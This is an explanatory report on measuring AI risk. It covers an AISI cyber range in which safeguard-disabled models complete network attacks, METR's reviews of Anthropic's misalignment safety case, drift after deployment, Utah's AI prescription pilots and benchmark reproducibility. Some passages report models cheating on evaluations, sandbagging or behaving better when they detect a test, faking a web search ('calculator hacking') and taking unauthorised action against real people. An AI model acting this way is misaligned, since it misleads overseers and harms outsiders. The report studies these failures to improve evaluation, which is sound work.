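But three conditions made the task easier than a real attack through a public product. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so they didn't refuse. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for the intruder or responded. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that an error in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

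Zorz lists further limits from AISI's technical report. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, which is unusual for a company today. Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack, but others may make it easier, because real users fall for tricks and old forgotten systems often have weaknesses.

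The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they don't show how the rate would vary across companies.

The test does show that these models can carry out a complete attack on a fairly well-protected network if nobody intervenes and they start with the extra access. A developer therefore can't argue that the risk is low simply because the models are incapable of such an attack. The result also fits part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, which includes devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet that threshold.

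These results don't show what a member of the public can do with the same model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might steer them past a problem they couldn't solve alone. Nobody will know whether the models would have succeeded without the router error until someone fixes it and reruns the test.

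### What safeguards and access rules change

What the December result means for a deployment depends on who can reach the model and with which tools.

| Deployment | Who can use it | What stands in an attacker's way |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund assistant | Anyone with a browser | The supplier's safeguards, the shop's filter, short conversations, no tools for reaching other networks |
| The supplier's developer interface | Paying customers | The supplier's safeguards, account checks and monitoring |
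| A version with relaxed cyber safeguards | Security firms the supplier has vetted | Vetting, contracts and logs |
| An equally capable model that anyone can download | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing that the developer controls |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack used 73.1 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the shop limits each conversation to 20,000 tokens, an attacker would need more than 3,600 conversations to use that many tokens, and would have to carry the results from one to the next by hand. For this threat, the shop's assistant adds little risk beyond what the supplier's own products already create. The shop should worry more about someone using another AI system to attack its network.

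Downloadable models affect the risk estimate because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warns that this gap does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in performance. If the gap did hold, a safeguard on a closed model would give defenders roughly half a year before attackers blocked from using that model could turn to a downloadable one with similar cyber performance.

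Past attacks also suggest that the most capable model is not always the main concern. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of them exploited new kinds of weakness, but cheap models and ready-made tools had made attackers faster and more persistent. These attackers had probably been limited more by labour than by skill, and a cyber range that tests only whether a model can defeat strong defences would miss the change.

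### Two readings of a failed dangerous task

When a model fails to break into a network during a test, the developer may conclude that the model is safe in that respect, but the score is also consistent with a sceptic's view that the test was too weak to bring out what the model can do.

How far a failure should reassure anyone depends on how often a capable model would fail the test too. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, and f the chance that a model with the ability fails anyway. If a model without it always fails, then after a failure

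P(has the ability) = πf ÷ (πf + 1 − π)

If the probability starts at 50%, a strong test with f at 10% lowers it to 9%, while a weak test with f at 60% lowers it to 37.5%.

Several things can raise f. A model may run out of computing budget. For example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. A model may also refuse because of safety training, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to separate refusals from inability. Or it may fail deliberately if it can tell it is being tested.

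A model may also fail because it gets stuck on something the test isn't meant to measure. In April, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never properly faced the industrial ones. AISI therefore said the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version's three successes support that caution, though they don't show that the April version could have succeeded.

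Evaluators can reduce the chance that a capable model fails the test by raising the budget until results stop improving, starting some runs beyond the step where the model got stuck, and confirming that a human expert can finish the task in the same environment. If the model still fails, that is decent evidence that it can't do the task.

Even then, it covers only that kind of task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the security firm's "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones. The same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. A developer with only the Elite result could have presented it as a sign that strong defences still held.

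Evaluators also need to check successes. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a model that solved a task may only have found a shortcut around it. More realistic tests can also be dangerous. During what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### METR's review of a whole risk argument

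No single test could settle whether a model might cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means acting against its developer's intentions. So a developer has to combine many tests, observations and safeguards into an argument, often called a *safety case*, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds such an argument from eight main claims. Three of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from the faults that remain. A fourth is that the list of threats is good enough, which matters because the other claims cover only threats that somebody thought of. Anthropic is most concerned about its own internal use of the models and considers catastrophic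 harm from outside use unlikely by comparison.

METR's staff reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended aims.

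They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for agreeing matters as much as the verdict. In a simplified version of the argument,

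P(catastrophe) = P(capable enough) × P(misaligned, if capable) × P(controls fail, if both)

Multiplying invented values of 5%, 10% and 20% gives 0.1%. If the next model is certainly capable enough, the first value becomes 100% and the result rises to 2%, even though alignment and controls are no worse. If the evidence about alignment is also too weak to rule out 50% for the second value, the result could be 10%. A risk rating that depends on limited capability may therefore not hold for the next model.

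Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from the evidence it described but could not check that evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later review with much more access, reached a similarly divided verdict on a different threat, the automation of AI research. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because models should cross a warning threshold well before they become dangerous.

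Even with better access, reviewers would lack an agreed method for judging the evidence. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

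## How can measurement continue once a system is in use?

The refund assistant will start to change soon after launch, as the supplier updates the model and the shop adds tools or rewrites rules. Customers' behavior changes too, as they learn what the assistant responds to and ask different questions in different seasons. Such changes, known as *drift*, can make an old result wrong without anyone noticing.

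### Why results expire

Two different kinds of drift can look identical in a single figure. With 30% routine questions and 70% disputes, the supplier's model got 70.5% of the shop's answers right. Suppose a later check finds only 67%. Either of these changes would explain it:

More disputes: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

A worse model: 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 55% = 67%

If only the mix of customer questions has changed, the assistant is as good as it was before, and the shop may just need more staff for disputes. If the supplier has changed the system, the shop should ask for the old version back. To tell which has happened, the shop can count the topics of its chats and send the same 200 test questions through the live system every night. Customers can't affect the test questions, so a clear drop in the nightly score suggests that the system has changed.

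Changes in how customers behave are harder to spot. Someone might post on a forum that the assistant gives in whenever a customer mentions the small claims court. Wrong payments would then rise, while the nightly score and the mix of topics stayed the same. Drift can also make a system appear to improve. If customers with difficult problems give up on the assistant and telephone instead, the remaining chats are easier, so its measured accuracy rises.

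Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can drift substantially between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. At the median, the rate of a given misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those periods, so changes in user behaviour may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a business that retests only when its supplier announces a new model will miss much of this variation.

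### What each kind of record misses

The shop has several sources of evidence after launch, and each has a different blind spot.

| Record | What the shop can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | What customers asked, and what the assistant answered and paid | Whether customers understood the answer, and anyone who never opened the chat |
| Sampled human review | Whether experienced staff think the answers were right | Rare errors outside the sample, and facts that never came up in the chat |
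| User reports | Problems that customers notice and resent | Errors that customers don't recognise or that benefit them |
| Incident reports | How a serious failure happened | How common such failures are, and the ones nobody wrote up |
| Outcome data | Whether customers got the money they were owed | The reason, and any harm that takes longer to appear |

User reports are especially easy to misread. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 100 customers a month, 30% of them realise it, and 20% of those complain, so the shop receives six complaints. If the shop then adds a complaint button to the chat window and the share who complain rises to 40%, it receives twelve, although the assistant hasn't changed. A customer who got £60 too much will probably never complain.

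Sampled review avoids this bias but is slow to detect a change. Suppose staff read 100 random chats a week, and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 3%. About one weekly sample in five will still contain no more than one error. After four weeks the change should be fairly obvious, with about twelve errors instead of the expected four. By then the assistant has handled 10,000 chats and given about 200 more customers a wrong answer than it would have before the update.

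The shop can do better by using order numbers to link chats to payments and any later complaints. Staff can then look first at chats where the assistant promised one amount and the shop paid another.

### Staged review of AI prescriptions in Utah

Two pilots in Utah show how a regulator might combine these records. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year trial of an app that prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the approval came with three stages of physician review. The app analyses photographs of the patient's face along with clinical information. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

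In the pilot described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the last stage, physicians review only a weekly sample.

Accounts of the details differ. According to the company's description, reported in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026), two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, and the last stage uses a 10% sample each month. Physicians also review every case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a clinician. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring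 the total to about 600.

As with the shop's 300 test conversations, a review that finds no errors may just be lucky. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none is:

100 cases: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

500 cases: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The first stage alone could therefore easily miss an error that affects one patient in 100, while 500 reviews would almost certainly include at least one example. Reviews are much less likely to include rarer errors. The table includes 250 cases because, in another pilot listed by the Utah Department of Commerce, a clinician reviews the first 250 requests.

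| Cases reviewed | No error seen if the rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 250 | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 5% |

An error that seriously injures one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in the first two stages. Physicians would have to review about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing one, which means 300,000 prescriptions at a 10% sampling rate. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. If the app does badly with patients over 50 and few of them sign up in the first months, the reviews will reveal little about them.

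Reviewing every side effect is much better for finding rare harm, because physicians examine cases where something has already gone wrong. It depends on patients reporting their symptoms, which the app's weekly check-ins should encourage. Limiting the app to creams and gels for mild and moderate acne probably improves safety more than either kind of review, since it rules out many of the worst mistakes.

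### What counts as agreement?

Nolla can move to the next stage only if the state approves in writing, no serious adverse events have occurred and its agreement with physicians reaches 95%. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the last stage could not begin before 28 December 2026.

One hundred cases are a weak test of the 95% requirement. If physicians would agree with an app 93% of the time in the long run, it would still have a 29% chance of reaching 95 agreements out of 100. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, which is only slightly above the requirement.

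The agreement rate also depends on how the company counts agreement. In the other Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, a system made by Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

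Under a 95% requirement like Nolla's, 91% would fail and 97% would pass. The higher figure accounts for disagreement between physicians in only one direction. A second physician could approve a recommendation that the first had questioned, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. A second physician would presumably have objected to some of those too.

In the remaining 28% of cases, the system passed the request to a physician, who considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would be convenient for patients, but the 91% figure would then describe an earlier version of the system. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool with less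 scrutiny than it received at first. It would be sensible to return a substantially changed system to an earlier stage.

An early update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that, after about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. A practitioner still had to authorise every renewal at that point, so the lack of reported incidents reflects the combined work of practitioners and the system, and isn't evidence of how the system would perform alone. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

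Critics object to both the direction and the details of such plans. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) argues that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The physicians' organisation ACP wants independently validated evidence before any system renews prescriptions by itself. That demand seems reasonable because Doctronic's own physicians supplied the published results. The state has since started an independent review. Permanently reviewing every case would be safer, but would remove most of the saving in physicians' time.

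### Who can see the data?

Nolla collects the evidence the state will use to judge it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring its system. The company may give data to the state and to state-vetted auditors, but has to remove identifying details from individual records before sharing them for outside validation. Monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Researchers without the state's approval generally can't obtain the records unless patients consent, so they can't check the agreement rate.

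Developers of general chatbots have far more conversations to study and stronger reasons to keep them private. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for studying conversations without having employees read them. A language model writes a short description of each conversation that leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title. Clio then removes groups with too few users, and analysts see only the titles, summaries and sizes of those that remain.

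In the shop, such a system might report that 340 customers asked whether they could return sale shoes. This could reveal a new topic that nobody had thought to test. But the rule that protects privacy also hides rare problems. If the shop removed every group with fewer than 50 customers, the results would leave out a fault that affected twelve people. A model could also describe a conversation wrongly, and analysts who never read the original wouldn't know.

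Anthropic has since used similar methods to study agents. Its early 2026 study of Claude Code, a programming agent, found that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Apparently, they had stopped checking every action in advance and stepped in when something looked wrong. A test with first-time users would therefore poorly reflect how people supervise the agent after several months.

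Outsiders cannot check such figures, because only the company can go back to the conversations and count again. The shop can do this for its own assistant if its contract lets it keep the logs.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Real conversations are also less likely than invented ones to seem like tests to a model. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score won't apply to ordinary use.

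Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations that it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, then

measured rate: 1% × 2% = 0.02%

rate in use: 95% × 2% = 1.9%

The true rate is 95 times the measured one.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has influenced evaluations of whether they act as their developers intend. According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organisation Apollo Research cited this awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

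Evaluators can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it has detected a test. Forkast reports that Apollo found mentions of an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could mean that the newer model detects tests less often, or that it mentions them less often when it does.

Williams and colleagues compared three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model read a finished conversation and judged whether it came from a test. The other two measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test and how often it discussed oversight in general (*metagaming*). The middle column covers real conversations that the researchers replayed.

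| Measure | Real use | Replayed real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first row makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", and a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. But the 76% in the last row comes from tests of whether models cheat to get a better score, where awareness could distort the results most.

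### Tests built from real conversations

The replayed conversations in the table come from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Researchers take recent conversations with an old model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader measures the share of these replies that contain each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers use that share as the forecast for the new model. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

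OpenAI also has an older kind of test that uses real conversations in which existing models had given poor answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately difficult cases don't represent average use, but they are useful for checking whether a known weakness has improved. Deployment simulation samples conversations evenly, so it can also estimate how often a fault will occur.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a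 typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a forecast, the simulation's forecasts got the direction right 12 times, while forecasts based on the difficult cases were right 7 times.

Overall, the simulation did about as well as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was in forecasting large changes, and it was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially. OpenAI's summary for general readers leaves out the overall result. Large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows beforehand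 which rates will change.

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because this used the right model and the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation turned out to be the main source of the biggest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

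However, an automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking, then a new behaviour, before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common fault, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

Sessions with agents are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed, and a new model could do damage if it had access to live systems. In a trial on about 120,000 sessions with a coding agent, researchers therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Without extra help, the imitation was poor, and a second model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure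 rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside evaluators don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent evaluator could use WildChat as a rough check, but it would be a poor basis for blocking a release.

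Even with private data, old conversations don't show how people will use a new ability. A refund assistant that has never been able to send money has no logs of customers trying to make it overpay. The researchers also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and everyone who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. And the method can't measure faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays have less than a 10% chance of including it, so red teaming is still necessary for failures that rare.

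The shop could use a small version of the same method. Before accepting a new model, it could replay 1,000 recent chats and have staff read the replies that differ in substance from the old ones. The replayed chats would contain the old assistant's earlier messages, so the shop would also need some complete new conversations to see how the new model handles a dispute from the beginning.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

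The EU AI Act requires the provider of a *high-risk* system to monitor it for as long as it is in service, by collecting and analysing evidence about its performance. Deployers have to watch how the system works, keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents.

A *serious incident* is a malfunction or other event that leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider has to report it to the national authorities once it establishes a link with the system or finds one reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

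The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, but kept the date for developers of the most capable general models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

| Who has the duty | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general models with systemic risk, who must track and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, with enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |
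| Providers and deployers of systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A tool that ranks job applicants, like the one the rail operator is considering, would fall into the second group. Until December 2027, the operator could use it without these monitoring duties.

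Reporting deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, so they do little unless somebody is looking for problems. A biased ranking tool may break the law for months without anyone recognising an incident, because rejected applicants rarely know how it ranked others. The provider would have to compare outcomes between groups to detect the bias.

The refund assistant is probably not high-risk under the Act, and a wrongly refused £60 refund is very unlikely to count as a serious incident. The shop's supplier may have to report serious incidents involving the underlying model, but it has no duty to look for mistakes about the shop's returns policy. The shop will have to find those itself, and it may have to pay for any it misses, as Air Canada did.

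## What do shared tests and records of results require?

If other shops run similar assistants, a mistake that one shop finds will often matter to the rest. To use each other's results, they need tests that everyone runs the same way and records detailed enough to show when someone ran them differently. Researchers often lack both, even for well-known public benchmarks.

### One test, three scores

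In 2023, people noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The disputed test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face staff described in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* how they ran the same questions through three public programs: the original code, Stanford's HELM and a "harness" from the non-profit EleutherAI.

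| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by about seven points in the first two programs but lost to it by four in the third.

The prompts differed slightly (the harness, for example, left out a line naming the subject), but the scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM had the model write an answer and marked anything but the right letter as wrong. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

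The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every token has a probability of 80%, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 33% and one of ten tokens has a probability of 11%. A model could therefore give the right letter the highest probability but be marked wrong because the right answer was longer. The harness's scoring was probably the main cause of the difference in scores, because the original code and HELM also had different prompts and still gave nearly equal scores. However, Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring separately. Volunteers later changed the harness to match the original.

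Hugging Face could trace the disagreement because all three programs were public. According to Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), most developers did not report using open test software for their own MMLU scores, and some had tested internal versions of their models that outsiders couldn't obtain.

### Agents, interfaces and random answers

Prompt wording now matters less on simple tests. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's answers are), but scores varied about as much across repeated runs with the same setup.

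Agents' scores are more sensitive to the test setup. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between two ways of connecting to its model. Tau-bench resembles a test of the refund assistant because a second language model plays the user. The choice of that model can also change the score.

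The company hosting a model can cause errors too. Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Services that pass requests on to hosts can also introduce faults. In one case, the host didn't receive the correct setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings.

Question-by-question results make such faults easier to find. For *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran 14 HELM tests on three older models and compared each score with the official one. In one test, the question numbers all matched but none of the 1,000 questions did, because an update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows from which HELM drew its sample. In another, a model called Pythia had officially scored zero because its answers began with a line break, which the software treated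 as the end of the answer.

On a third test, about 92% of the individual scores matched for each model. This test used a high temperature, so two correct runs could easily differ. If a model has the same chance p of getting each question right, two independent runs agree on a share of

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 4%, that is 92%. The mismatch was therefore probably chance rather than a mistake.

### What an Every Eval Ever record contains

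Every Eval Ever is a shared format for test results and a public collection of them. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. Each record covers one run of a test on one model and has up to five parts.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who supplied the result, and whether the evaluator was the developer or an outsider |
| Model | Its name and version, and the company or software that ran it |
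| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, prompt template, tools |
| Results | The dataset, the metric, the score and its uncertainty |
| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, the model's output and its score |

A record of results needs to define its metric as well as name it. *Perplexity*, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. For Llama-2-7B on the same text, perplexity is 5.47 if N counts tokens and 8.79 if it counts words. Someone who compared the two numbers without knowing how N was counted would think the model had changed.

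Contributors upload their records to Hugging Face. Converters turn the output of HELM, the EleutherAI harness and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's test software) into records, so contributors don't have to retype it. A program checks that the required fields are present and have the right type, and warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. These checks can catch errors such as a missing model name, but not establish whether a score is true.

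Maintainers don't overwrite an accepted record, because someone may already have used it in an analysis. Under the project's proposed rules, a corrected record links to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a warning. Both LLaMA 65B scores can stay in the collection, each labelled with the software that produced it.

By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating its roughly 230,000 results would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, assuming 1,000 short questions per result.

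The collection grew this large partly because it accepts incomplete records. About 71% of its results came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often leave out test settings. In 98% of all results, the field for the company that ran the model is empty or marked "unknown", so for most of these scores nobody can now check whether that company caused an error. However, a stricter format would have excluded most of the collection.

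### What Evaluation Cards add

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The team's website shows whether others could repeat a test, how well its benchmark is documented, who reported the score and whether different sources agree. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain summary. The team applied this approach to about 102,000 results.

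| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the test? | 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting |
| How well is the benchmark documented? | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the 28 expected fields |
| Did more than one party report a score? | 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark have only one |
| Do different organisations agree? | 94 of 181 comparisons (51.9%) differ by more than the 5% threshold |

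The 96.5% is a direct count of empty fields, so it may include settings that were reported in a paper but never copied into the record. Developers supplied settings less often than outsiders did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both groups had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outsiders.

The median completeness score of 10.7% mainly reflects how few benchmarks the automated tool had described. The score amounts to three of 28 fields. The tool fills most of the other 25, but it had described only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a description from the tool scored 93% for completeness and the others scored 11%.

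Some of the apparent disagreements between organisations may also not be real. The software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark was right for 98.3% of models in a sample but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the scores being compared may come from different tests. Chance can also produce a difference of more than 5% on a small test. But GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations, which chance can't easily explain.

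### Inspect and its community collection

Many disagreements would disappear if evaluators ran the same code. Inspect, which is free to use, divides a test into three parts, as *BenchMarker* (2026) explains. The *task* is the data, the *solver* is the system that attempts it, and the *scorer* checks whether the system succeeded. To compare two suppliers, a shop could keep the same 500 refund questions and scorer and change only the solver.

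*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of running a public collection of more than 70 tests for Inspect. Volunteers adapted most of the tests from published papers, with five to ten engineers working under a project manager for five weeks. Each volunteer first wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. Before accepting a test, reviewers also read logs to check that a good model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model fail.

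The maintainers then run leading models on part of the test and compare the scores with the published ones. They investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common, because papers often omit the temperature or the exact version of the model.

To save money, contributors often test only 10 to 20% of the questions or stop after spending $100. If a model's true score is 80%, a correct copy of the test run on 50 questions would give a score that is off by more than five percentage points over a third of the time. When a check fails, it therefore makes sense to run more questions before looking for a bug.

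The maintainers also had to decide how often to repeat each question. If a model answers every question K times, the variance of its average score over n questions is roughly

(B + W/K) ÷ n

Here B is how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and W is how much its result on the same question varies between runs. Abbas and colleagues estimate both from ten runs of 100 questions and choose K so that W/K is much smaller than B. Suppose B is 0.10, W is 0.06 and the test has 500 questions:

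| Runs per question | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points |
| 3 | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points |

After three runs, almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so the money is better spent on new ones.

Saving individual answers makes comparisons between models more precise without further testing. If two models each get about 80% of 500 questions right, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points when an evaluator has only the totals. If the evaluator can see that the models had different results on only 50 questions, the margin falls to about 2.8 points.

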